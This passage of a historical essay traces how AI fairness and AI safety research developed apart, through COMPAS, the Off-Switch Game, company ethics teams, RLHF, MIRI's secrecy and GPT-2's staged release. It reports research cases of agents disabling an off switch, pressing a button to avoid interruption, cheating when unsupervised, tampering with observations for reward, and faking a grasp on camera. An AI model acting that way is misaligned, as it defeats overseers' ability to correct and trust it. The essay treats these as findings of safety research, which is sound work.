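The makers of the score could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30 per cent too. That group would then have 210 wrong high-risk labels and 210 correct ones, so a high-risk label would be right 70 per cent of the time in one group and 50 per cent in the other. Some difference of this kind has to remain unless the base rates are equal or the score's high-risk labels are never wrong.

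This was true of COMPAS, the commercial score that ProPublica had investigated. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. A given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, but the false positive rate was 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that if courts jailed everyone with a high-risk label for twelve months and nobody else, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would serve on average about 2.6 months more than white defendants who were not going to reoffend (12 × (0.45 − 0.23)).

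She noted that such scores tend to be more accurate than professionals' judgement, and did not conclude that courts should give them up. She also wrote that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Her equation takes the base rate as given, but Crawford and Calo would have asked how far heavier policing of one group had raised its recorded rate.

### One person and one robot

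Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley published that year's best-known piece of safety mathematics, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper turned Russell's idea of a machine that starts out unsure what people want into a game between a robot and one human. The robot can disable its off switch and carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or describe the plan to the human and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

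Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected values are then

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a human who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

If the robot had to decide alone, it would do best to switch itself off, abandoning a plan that was probably good. Because the human can stop the plan if it is bad, the robot can defer to her instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, meaning one who allows a plan exactly when it does her no harm. If the robot also considers both good and bad outcomes possible, deferring is strictly better than either acting without consulting her or switching itself off.

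The case for deferring depends largely on the assumption that she is rational. If she makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, which is still the best of the three options. But suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is worth +10. Acting at once is then worth 9.7, while deferring to someone who is wrong one time in ten is worth about 8.9, so the robot does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The danger is that a machine might mistakenly be just as confident about overruling a competent adult.

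*The Off-Switch Game* mostly studies a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), calls this and another of its simplifications typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot should do for any pattern of human error.

A full solution to either problem would do nothing to solve the other. In Chouldechova's equation, the software has no aims and makes no choices. Even if COMPAS had done exactly what its owners wanted, it would still have produced different error rates for black and white defendants. The off-switch game has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that she could stand for humanity as a whole, and they left adding a second human to future work. A robot that deferred to her perfectly would carry out a discriminatory plan if she approved of it. A researcher could therefore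 spend years on one problem without coming across the other.

### Arguments, divisions of labour and silence

Crawford's essay argued directly against the safety community, but no safety text argued in return that discrimination was unimportant. The sharpest criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was of a way of discussing safety. Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios involving superintelligence can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They listed MIRI and FHI under the heading "Futurist Community" and observed that neither had done much work on modern machine learning. But Amodei and colleagues were not outsiders. Paul Christiano, one of the six, had attended MIRI's first workshop and held an FLI grant.

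*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed a friendly division of labour with fairness research. It said "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" before turning to accidents. Near the end it cited *Fairness Through Awareness*, the 2008 paper on discrimination-aware data mining and a paper on hiring by algorithm, and predicted that research on such topics would overlap usefully with research on accidents. The prediction was more than politeness, since the paper drew on some knowledge of the fairness literature, most of which was technical enough for safety researchers to use.

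But Amodei and colleagues also judged danger in a way that made most fairness research seem less urgent. They thought accidents would matter more as machines acted with less supervision, and that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech software, have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". COMPAS also only gives a recommendation, which a judge can ignore, and the same is true of many lending and hiring systems that fairness researchers studied. If Amodei and colleagues had started with a system used in court, they could hardly have made autonomy their main measure of risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of their five problems with real cases to find out what the framework had overlooked, so the categories themselves could be applied to systems in use.

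The documents' omissions are harder to interpret. Diakopoulos and colleagues said they were leaving out privacy but did not mention advanced AI, which suggests they had not considered including it. FLI's omission is stranger, because the White House had warned of discrimination the previous May and Calo gave feedback on the draft of FLI's priorities. Russell and his co-authors thanked him and cited his proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. He contributed to FLI's list well before he and Crawford wrote that fears about the future were distracting researchers. His example shows that a lawyer could take part in both discussions. It also suggests that involving a lawyer was not enough to bring discrimination into the safety agenda, at least when he came as an expert on robots and liability.

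Writers on both sides sometimes touched on the other's subject without pursuing it. In their article, Crawford and Calo mentioned a "red button" that researchers could use to stop an AI system that was getting out of control, citing the paper on interruptible machines by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. They presented the button as a Google proposal and, along with the company's hurried correction of its photo labels, as an example of how firms respond to public concern. The attribution was accurate but incomplete. Google owned DeepMind, but Crawford and Calo did not mention that Armstrong worked at FHI, one of the institutes most concerned with superintelligence.

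Amodei and colleagues, writing about safety, came equally close to a fairness problem. As an experiment on distributional shift, they suggested building a speech recogniser that detects when it is likely to be wrong. They reported that existing systems did badly on noisy recordings and accented speech, and were usually overconfident in their mistakes. They treated an accent, like background noise, as a difference from the training data. A fairness researcher would have asked which speakers the software misunderstood and how the errors affected them.

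## Ethics teams and safety teams inside the companies

Several of the people behind these documents worked for the same few companies. Crawford was at Microsoft. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were at Google when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Google also owned DeepMind, where Laurent Orseau had worked on interruptible machines. By the end of 2017 Google and DeepMind each employed some people to study fairness or ethics and others to study safety. Companies were a likely place for the two communities to work together, because colleagues could meet without organising a conference and shared their employer's products and data.

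### Microsoft

The fairness researchers at Microsoft's New York laboratory belonged to a group called FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI), which Crawford co-founded. The group probably existed by March 2017, judging by the file date of a group photograph on Microsoft Research's web page *FATE*. Microsoft had, in effect, hired part of the fairness community and let it continue its work. By 2018 the group's members included Hanna Wallach, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, and Solon Barocas, who had co-organised it. When the group advertised for postdoctoral researchers that year, Microsoft Research promised that the recruits could set their own research agenda.

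*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which Timnit Gebru wrote with Wallach, Crawford and four others, was typical of FATE's work. It proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining what it contains and how it was collected, much as electronic components come with datasheets.

FATE's description of its work, reposted as *FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics) in AI* (2020), includes a question about how to balance a system's need for "exploration" with fairness to users. In machine learning, exploration means trying an action to see what happens, and both groups were concerned with it. Amodei and colleagues had worried about a robot that explores by putting a wet mop into a socket. FATE's researchers were presumably thinking of people who get worse service than other users because a website is experimenting on them.

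Microsoft's other body, Aether (AI and ethics in engineering and research), was a committee that advised the company on what to build and sell. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016. Horvitz, who directed Microsoft Research, chaired it. The members came from law, policy and ethics as well as engineering, and they divided much of the work among expert groups. In 2017 one of these groups drew up criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI. A proposed product would need a special review if its use or misuse was reasonably likely to do any of the following:

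- cause somebody serious physical or psychological injury
- affect somebody's legal status or access to credit, work, housing or similar opportunities
- restrict human rights, including freedom from discrimination.

Microsoft used the same review procedure for systems that could physically harm people, such as a surgical robot, and systems that could make unfair decisions about them, such as a bail score. Reviewers compared each case with earlier ones and advised the product team. They took new or difficult cases to the full committee, which could present options to Microsoft's senior leadership.

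In April 2018 Horvitz told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University that "significant sales have been cut off" as a result, GeekWire reported. CIO Dive reported that these were sales to potential customers. In other deals Microsoft had limited how its technology could be used, for example by banning its use for face recognition. Horvitz named no customers and Microsoft gave no further details, so outsiders couldn't tell how many sales it had refused or what they were worth. He also had an interest in showing that his committee mattered. Still, no research team at Microsoft, Google or DeepMind is known to have had comparable power over sales.

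Horvitz was unusual because he had worked on both near-term and long-term questions. He had convened the 2009 Asilomar meeting on the long-term future of AI, and he helped organise FLI's Puerto Rico conference in 2015. His Carnegie Mellon lecture covered voter manipulation and the denial of services to people who need them. He also asked how to find the blind spots of a system that has been trained entirely in a simulator and then has to act in the real world, a problem Amodei and colleagues had called distributional shift.

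Aether's criteria applied to Microsoft's proposed products, so superintelligence was unlikely to come up. Its experts later examined much more capable systems, including GPT-4 before its release. The same committee could do this because its remit was based on what a system might do to people, regardless of which research community had raised the concern.

### Google

In mid-2016 Amodei, Olah and their co-author Dan Mané all worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. By the end of the year Amodei was writing for OpenAI's blog, and Olah later moved to OpenAI too. Google's best-known ethics groups took shape in 2017 and 2018, after Amodei, one of the co-authors most likely to take an interest in them, had left.

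One of these groups was PAIR (People + AI Research), which Google launched in July 2017 under the data visualisation specialists Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg. They wanted engineers and ordinary users to be able to understand AI systems and work with them. This subject was more relevant to both fairness and safety research than that of any other team at Google. In 2018 they and five colleagues published TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a program labelling a picture "zebra". Fairness researchers could use it to check whether a classifier relies on signs of gender, and safety researchers could use it to see whether a system has learned the concept its designer intended.

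Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which Gebru joined in 2018 after working at Microsoft. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of MIT had shown that commercial face analysis software made a disproportionate share of its errors on darker-skinned women. At Google, Gebru continued the documentation work she had begun with FATE. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine learning model attach a one- or two-page document. Eight of the nine authors had Google addresses, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto. They presented the paper at FAT* in Atlanta.

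A model card lists who made a model, what it is for and what people should not use it for. It also describes the test data and gives error rates for different groups, including combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explained the need for combinations with a 1976 case in which Emma DeGraffenreid and other black women lost a discrimination lawsuit against General Motors. The judges saw that the company hired many women as secretaries and many black people in its factories, but missed that the secretaries were white and the black factory workers were men. Separate figures for women and for black employees could not have shown this.

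One of Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards described Perspective, software from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores online comments for "toxicity", or rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The testers used template sentences that differed only in the word for a group of people. The first version performed badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", a problem some users had already noticed. The fifth version performed much more evenly across groups. The Perspective team made these corrections before anyone wrote the card, so the example shows what a card can record but isn't evidence that cards improve products. Mitchell and colleagues suggested only that teams might find such faults earlier if cards became routine.

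The other card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, relied on test data labeled by age and gender but not by race or skin type, although earlier research had found large errors associated with them. Mitchell and colleagues disclosed this gap in the card. They also admitted that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits as a further check.

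Model cards could have been quite useful to a safety researcher. A card might cover factors such as the type of camera, the lighting and the humidity, and a model that works in one set of conditions may fail in another. Amodei and colleagues had discussed this kind of failure at the same company two years earlier. None of the 51 references in the model cards paper is to their work or to any other paper on the control of advanced AI.

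Model cards spread well beyond Google. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them and reported that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. The team's influence came mainly through such proposals, and it lacked the authority to protect its own members. In December 2020 Google ousted Gebru after a dispute over a paper on large language models.

### DeepMind's safety team

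DeepMind's technical safety researchers sorted their work into three categories. Specification means defining what a system is for, robustness means making it work despite disturbances, and assurance means being able to monitor, understand and control it. *Safe Machine Learning*, the announcement of a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, used the same categories.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already turned eight problems of specification and robustness into simple computer games. Each is played on a board of at most ten squares by ten, where a program learns by trial and error to earn points. A second score, hidden from the program, measures how well it does what the researchers really wanted. When the two scores differ, the problem is one of specification.

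In one game, a robot crosses a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. One square on the direct route has a 50% chance of stopping the robot until the game ends at 100 steps. This interruption represents a worker switching the robot off to avoid a collision. The robot can prevent it by pressing a button elsewhere. Suppose the direct route takes 6 steps and the detour to the button takes 10. The direct route earns 50 − 6 = 44 points half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −28. The detour always earns 50 − 10 = 40, so a program that maximises points should press the button. The hidden score favours the direct route because it counts only games without an interruption, in which the direct route earns 44 points and the detour 40.

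Leike and colleagues trained two standard programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each game. They used 20 different random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to it, as Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted for programs of that type, but only after a small change to how it recorded interruptions. In another game, both programs took a forbidden shortcut when no supervisor was present. In a third, they earned points for watering tomatoes by altering what they saw instead of watering the plants. When the researchers moved the lava in a room the programs had learned to cross, both behaved erratically and sometimes ran into the lava.

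Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the specification failures were almost built into the games, since neither program could see the hidden score. They wanted to state the problems precisely enough for others to work on solutions, and the games do that. But results on a ten-by-ten board cannot show how often a real product would behave in these ways.

Leike and colleagues had a real example of the missing supervisor problem: diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only when it detected a test. The same trick would defeat a fairness audit that sends invented applicants to a lender's system, because the auditor has to assume that the system cannot tell them from real ones. Leike and colleagues did not pursue that connection. They had chosen problems with very powerful future systems in mind, and called the dangers of present systems a complementary subject.

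They consulted mostly people from DeepMind itself and the safety institutes. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped design the supervisor game, Toby Ord of FHI suggested the tomatoes, and Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano commented on drafts. Victoria Krakovna, one of the co-authors, had co-founded FLI. The acknowledgements in a later DeepMind paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), list Ord again, along with his FHI colleague Armstrong and another FLI founder, Anthony Aguirre. Shakir Mohamed, a DeepMind researcher who advised on both papers, is a partial exception because he later co-wrote a study of AI and colonialism.

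### DeepMind Ethics & Society

On 3 October 2017, the month before *AI Safety Gridworlds* appeared, DeepMind opened a separate research unit called Ethics & Society. Its heads were Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). They had eight staff and hoped to have about 25 within a year. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) said they wanted to bring in the humanities, social sciences and civil society. They cited Julia Angwin's investigation of racism in criminal justice software and Crawford and Calo's Nature article as examples of good research. They did not mention DeepMind's own safety team, although they began from the premise that AI should stay under "meaningful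 human control".

On paper, Ethics & Society was the industry's most deliberate attempt to bridge the two fields. Tom's Hardware's *DeepMind Will Research How To Keep AI Under Control, For Society's Benefit* listed themes including privacy and fairness, economic effects, accountability, unintended consequences, and AI's values and morals. The last two could easily have involved the safety team. New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) named Bostrom and the computer scientist Edward Felten, who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, among the unit's six unpaid outside fellows. The others were the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika of McKinsey. *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), a copy of a report in The Verge, said that the unit would work with both AI Now and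 the Leverhulme centre.

Critics doubted the independence of DeepMind's ethics unit. In Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), Ellen Tannam reported that the journalist Natasha Lomas had asked how a company could impartially study the ethics of a technology it hoped to profit from. The unit also launched at an awkward time, after the Royal Free hospital in London had given DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients for a trial without first asking their consent. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* noted that the UK's information commissioner had ruled against the trial.

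Lomas also wanted to know who sat on another body, the ethics board Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. The board had begun meeting in early 2016, but the company kept its membership secret. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said the board dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can), which he regarded as a matter for the next 10 to 30 years. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* noted no sign that the new public unit would examine DeepMind's own work. DeepMind did have a separate panel of nine outsiders to review its health projects.

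DeepMind's managers had therefore assigned long-term risks to a private board and present-day effects to a public research unit, and the technical safety team belonged to neither. This is the clearest case of a company's structure separating the two subjects.

### OpenAI and learning from preferences

OpenAI was much smaller than Google and does not seem to have had a separate fairness team in its first years. Amodei and Christiano worked on safety there. Their best-known early paper was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which they wrote with Tom Brown and three DeepMind researchers, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg.

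It offered a way round the problem of writing down a goal. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a number of points. If it gives the clips *R*₁ and *R*₂ points, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

*P* = e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂).

If the predictor gives 3 points to the first clip and 2 to the second, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is about 73 per cent. If people keep choosing the second clip, the predictor adjusts its points, and the program being trained then learns to behave in ways that earn more of them. The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without anyone having to write a formula for a backflip.

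Leike and colleagues warned in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that a program might exploit even a slight mistake in what it had learned about people's wishes. In one OpenAI test, a simulated robot made it look as if it was grasping an object by putting its hand between the object and the camera.

Jigsaw's engineers were meanwhile training Perspective on ordinary people's judgements of whether comments were toxic, and the software had learned to handle the word "gay" badly. That experience was directly relevant to OpenAI's method, because the people who compare the clips or label the comments determine what the system learns to favour, and it may treat a group badly if that group appears in the data mainly as a target of abuse. This mattered much more after 2022, when OpenAI used a descendant of the method to train ChatGPT. The safety team's research thus eventually had a larger effect on a product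 than anything a company ethics team published in these years.

### Organisation charts and hiring

The teams differed in their position and in the people they hired:

| Team | Position | Main backgrounds | Influence on products |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE | Microsoft Research, New York | Computer science and social science | Through research |
| Aether | Company-wide committee advising senior leaders | Engineering, law, policy and ethics | Could lead Microsoft to refuse or limit a sale |
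| Google Brain safety researchers | Deep learning research group | Machine learning | Through research |
| PAIR | Google research group | Visualisation, design and machine learning | Through tools and guidance |
| Ethical AI | Google research group | Mostly machine learning and language technology | Through documentation and advice |
| DeepMind safety | Part of DeepMind's research staff | Machine learning and mathematics | Through research |
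| DeepMind Ethics & Society | Separate research unit | Policy, with social scientists sought | None visible at its launch |
| OpenAI safety | Part of a small laboratory | Machine learning | Through training methods, mostly later |

The lack of joint work probably owes more to hiring than to managers separating the two subjects. The companies hired people who already belonged to different communities and already knew which problem they cared about. Barocas had co-founded the FAT/ML workshops before he joined FATE, Christiano had attended MIRI's first workshop in 2012, and Krakovna had helped to found FLI.

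Their collaborations also suggest that company structure was not the main obstacle to fairness and safety researchers working together. Researchers worked across company boundaries with others who shared their subject. Leike at DeepMind wrote with Christiano at OpenAI, and Gebru took her documentation project from Microsoft to Google. But none of these teams' main papers was written jointly by fairness and safety researchers at the same company.

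How managers chose to divide the work still made a difference. Microsoft had asked Aether's reviewers to judge products, so they could consider injury and discrimination together. But Microsoft had no team like DeepMind's working on the control of advanced AI, so Aether's experience doesn't show whether such researchers would have cooperated with FATE. DeepMind employed both kinds of researcher, but its ethics unit opened too late for the lack of joint papers in 2017 to mean much. In January 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that the technical and moral parts of the alignment problem depend on each other. He brought an ethicist's training to the safety team's central subject, which was possible once one company employed both ethicists and safety researchers.

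Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the combined company has two councils that work closely together. One reviews its work against Google's AI principles, and the other, the AGI Safety Council led by Legg, deals with extreme risks.

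## How each community published its work

Outside the companies, most researchers knew the other community only through its publications, and much of that work was easy to miss. Fairness researchers wrote mainly for conferences, journals and the press. Safety researchers posted a large share of their work on their own websites and forums, and from 2018 some deliberately published less.

### Proceedings, law reviews and institute reports

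Computer scientists with a new result on fairness usually sent it to a conference. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, describes the process, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Authors submit a paper of about eight pages by a fixed deadline, and other researchers judge its scientific merit. The conference posts accepted papers on its website and may invite their authors to give a talk or present a poster. Many authors also upload the paper to arXiv, a free site that does not require peer review. Anyone may then use the ideas as long as they cite the paper. Colleagues also expect authors to release their code, and often the trained model, so that others can check the result. Employers look for papers at the leading conferences when they hire, so young researchers have a strong reason to write them.

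The FAT* organisers kept this procedure but, as ACM FAccT records, chose a committee from many disciplines in 2018. The same committee considered proofs, audits and case studies. That year's papers appeared in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, an online series. From 2019 the ACM published the conference's papers in its digital library, where computer scientists of all specialities look for earlier work.

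Legal scholars mostly wrote for law reviews. In the United States, student editors choose most articles for these journals and check the footnotes, often without consulting outside experts. Barocas and Selbst published *Big Data's Disparate Impact* this way. Data and Society and AI Now issued reports under their own names, which let them act quickly. AI Now had a plan for impact assessments ready before New York City appointed its task force.

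Some of the fairness community's most influential work never went through peer review. Reviewing is slow, and reviewers can be hostile to unfamiliar methods. The best argument for peer review is that someone with no stake in a claim checks it for mistakes before a court or newspaper relies on it. This check mattered to researchers who were about to accuse large companies of selling biased products.

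### An audit and its effects

The best-documented case is *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial face analysis software. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes how the study reached the companies and reports a second round of tests on their products. Raji and Buolamwini presented it at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which began in the same year as FAT*.

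In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. They used photographs of members of parliament, which they had collected because some standard test sets contained as few as 5 per cent darker-skinned people. Their own set contained 46 per cent. On 19 December they sent their paper, "Gender Shades", to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++, with the companies' names left out. The New York Times reported the results seven weeks later, on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies. Buolamwini presented it at FAT* two weeks after that, together with IBM's results for an updated product.

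This procedure resembles one from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its makers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then tells the public. The researchers also named several competitors at once, so that each company had to worry about being the last to improve.

IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested all three on the same photographs and added two companies that the first study had left out. The "gap" in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups. Every product had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

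| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | no test | 8.7% | no test | 31.4 |
| Kairos | no test | 6.6% | no test | 22.5 |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so the table can't show that they improved more slowly than the companies in the first study. The evidence that the audit caused the improvements is better for IBM and Microsoft, since both referred to it when they announced their new versions. No company had received the photographs, but each could have built a similar collection from the paper's description and tuned its product to that.

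The second test also showed why outsiders needed to measure error rates. On its own version of the test, IBM had reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 16.97 per cent.

Making programs guess people's sex more fairly does not make face recognition fair in general. A US government study in 2019 found that some programs for checking whether two photographs show the same person gave 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Civil liberties campaigners and Kamala Harris, then a senator, still cited the audit of programs that guess sex in letters to companies and federal agencies about the use of face recognition.

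### Technical reports and forums

Safety researchers also used peer-reviewed conferences when they had suitable results. At NIPS in 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers presented the method they had used to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* went straight onto arXiv, and MIRI published its research agenda as a technical report on its own site.

MIRI's mathematicians had particular trouble finding a suitable journal or conference. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, complained that AI had no place for a researcher to report, in effect, that "we used to be confused about X" and are now a little less so. His example was MIRI's 2016 work on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Machine learning researchers had no use for it, and he did not expect them to. It also offered little to a conference reviewer looking for better performance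 on a standard test. Soares valued the work because a few years earlier nobody could have written down a theory of how to assign such probabilities, even in principle.

Safety researchers often shared their ideas informally. An idea might begin at a private workshop or in an online document shared with a few colleagues. The author would then post it on LessWrong or, from 2018, on the Alignment Forum, a site that LessWrong's team ran for technical work. Anyone could read the Alignment Forum, but only approved members could post there. Other researchers commented, sometimes within hours, and might reply with their own posts. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed several such posts among the institute's news, including one about problems with a proposal for making machines accept correction. A post could count as a contribution if it stated a problem more precisely, even without a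 proof or an experiment.

Publishing on a forum was fast, and it let people without academic jobs take part. An author could learn that an idea was wrong before working on it for a year, and the criticism stayed online for others to read. But readers had mostly chosen the forum because they already thought the subject was important, so they were unlikely to challenge its basic assumptions.

Donors also judged safety research, and *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assessed the year's work and the organisations that produced it to help them decide where to give. It described MIRI's mathematics as "unlikely to be produced by academics", which counted in the institute's favour for donors who wanted to fund neglected work.

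### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

On 22 November 2018 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced that the institute would keep most new results private. Its researchers would release a result only if they made a decision to do so, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered a new programme of writing software to test their ideas. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network by making many small corrections. Soares gave no technical details.

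Soares worried that a good theory of how to control advanced AI might also help people build it, and he used two pieces of mathematics to explain why this risk was hard to judge. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by giving every number in a calculation an upper and a lower limit. It does not make computers faster, so its inventors could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

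Several staff members had already noticed that this worry made them avoid ideas whose consequences they had not had time to consider. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares also thought that outsiders would lose little by waiting, just as other physicists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism to a few equations.

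Soares listed many of the objections himself. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get criticism from researchers elsewhere, help those researchers with its discoveries, and show donors that it deserved their money. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI had not accepted them years earlier because it then needed money and public attention more. Since FLI's Puerto Rico meeting in 2015, many other people had started trying to persuade researchers to care about safety.

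His reasons partly conflict, since publishing MIRI's mathematics could hardly have sped up machine learning researchers if they had no use for it. Soares answered that an idea might lead somewhere unexpected after five or ten years. That is possible, but outsiders cannot weigh the danger of a result they have not seen, and the evidence from the retreats consisted of the staff's own impressions. The strongest defence of the policy is that MIRI could publish a secret result later but could never withdraw a published one. At the end of 2020 the institute announced that the new programme had largely failed, but outsiders had seen too little of it to judge why.

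### GPT-2

Others besides MIRI doubted that openness was always good. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that developers should probably be open about their safety methods and goals. He thought openness about code and scientific results was mostly beneficial in the short term, but might later make a race between developers closer. A company six months ahead of its rivals can spend three months on safety tests and stay in front, but if openness has reduced its lead to two weeks, the same tests will put it behind. In its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, OpenAI also predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", although it expected to share more research on safety and policy.

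OpenAI acted on this ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a program trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent prose. About half its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, spam, abuse and impersonations in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that others could build a copy, and mainly wanted to give people time to discuss what to do. Ryan Calo, the law professor who had advised FLI and written with Kate Crawford, was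 among those who commented on a draft.

According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, academic language researchers were mostly hostile to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The first complaint was too strong, because GPT-2 greatly improved on earlier programs in a difficult test of guessing the last word of a passage. The best earlier program was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 99 equally likely words. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* put GPT-2's figure at 8.6 and people's at one or two.

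Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the technique behind such models, could not decide who was right. He estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. The delay would give everybody some time to prepare, which he compared to the warning computer security researchers give before they publish a flaw. But the price would not deter a foreign government planning to influence an election, though it was often too high for the people trying to detect that government's propaganda.

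Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, raised the objection closest to the fairness community's concerns, which was also about resources. She said in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* that withholding the model hurt students and academics in marginalised communities and did little to stop malicious copying. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and that independent researchers could not study these risks without the full model. Reisman and colleagues at AI Now had asked for similar outside access to the software that governments buy.

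Some safety researchers cared more about the precedent. Connor Leahy, a student, used free computing time from Google to train his own copy of GPT-2, announced that he would release it on 1 July, and invited people to change his mind. According to the LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an hour with three OpenAI employees did not persuade him, but a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI did. Leahy still stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he now thought that researchers would one day build something truly dangerous, and that by then they needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's requests for delay. He gave up little by holding back, because his copy turned out to be weaker than the small model OpenAI had already released, and one commenter called his decision purely symbolic.

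In May OpenAI settled on a "staged release" of larger and larger versions of GPT-2. The February version was 8 per cent of the full model's size, and the next was about a quarter, as MIT Technology Review reported. A half-size version followed in August, while selected outside partners studied the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* warned that a partner's findings or signs of misuse could still change the plan. Neither changed the plan, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

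OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size version 6.72 and the quarter-size version 6.07, so releasing the full model after the half-size one seemed to add little danger. It also reported that terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

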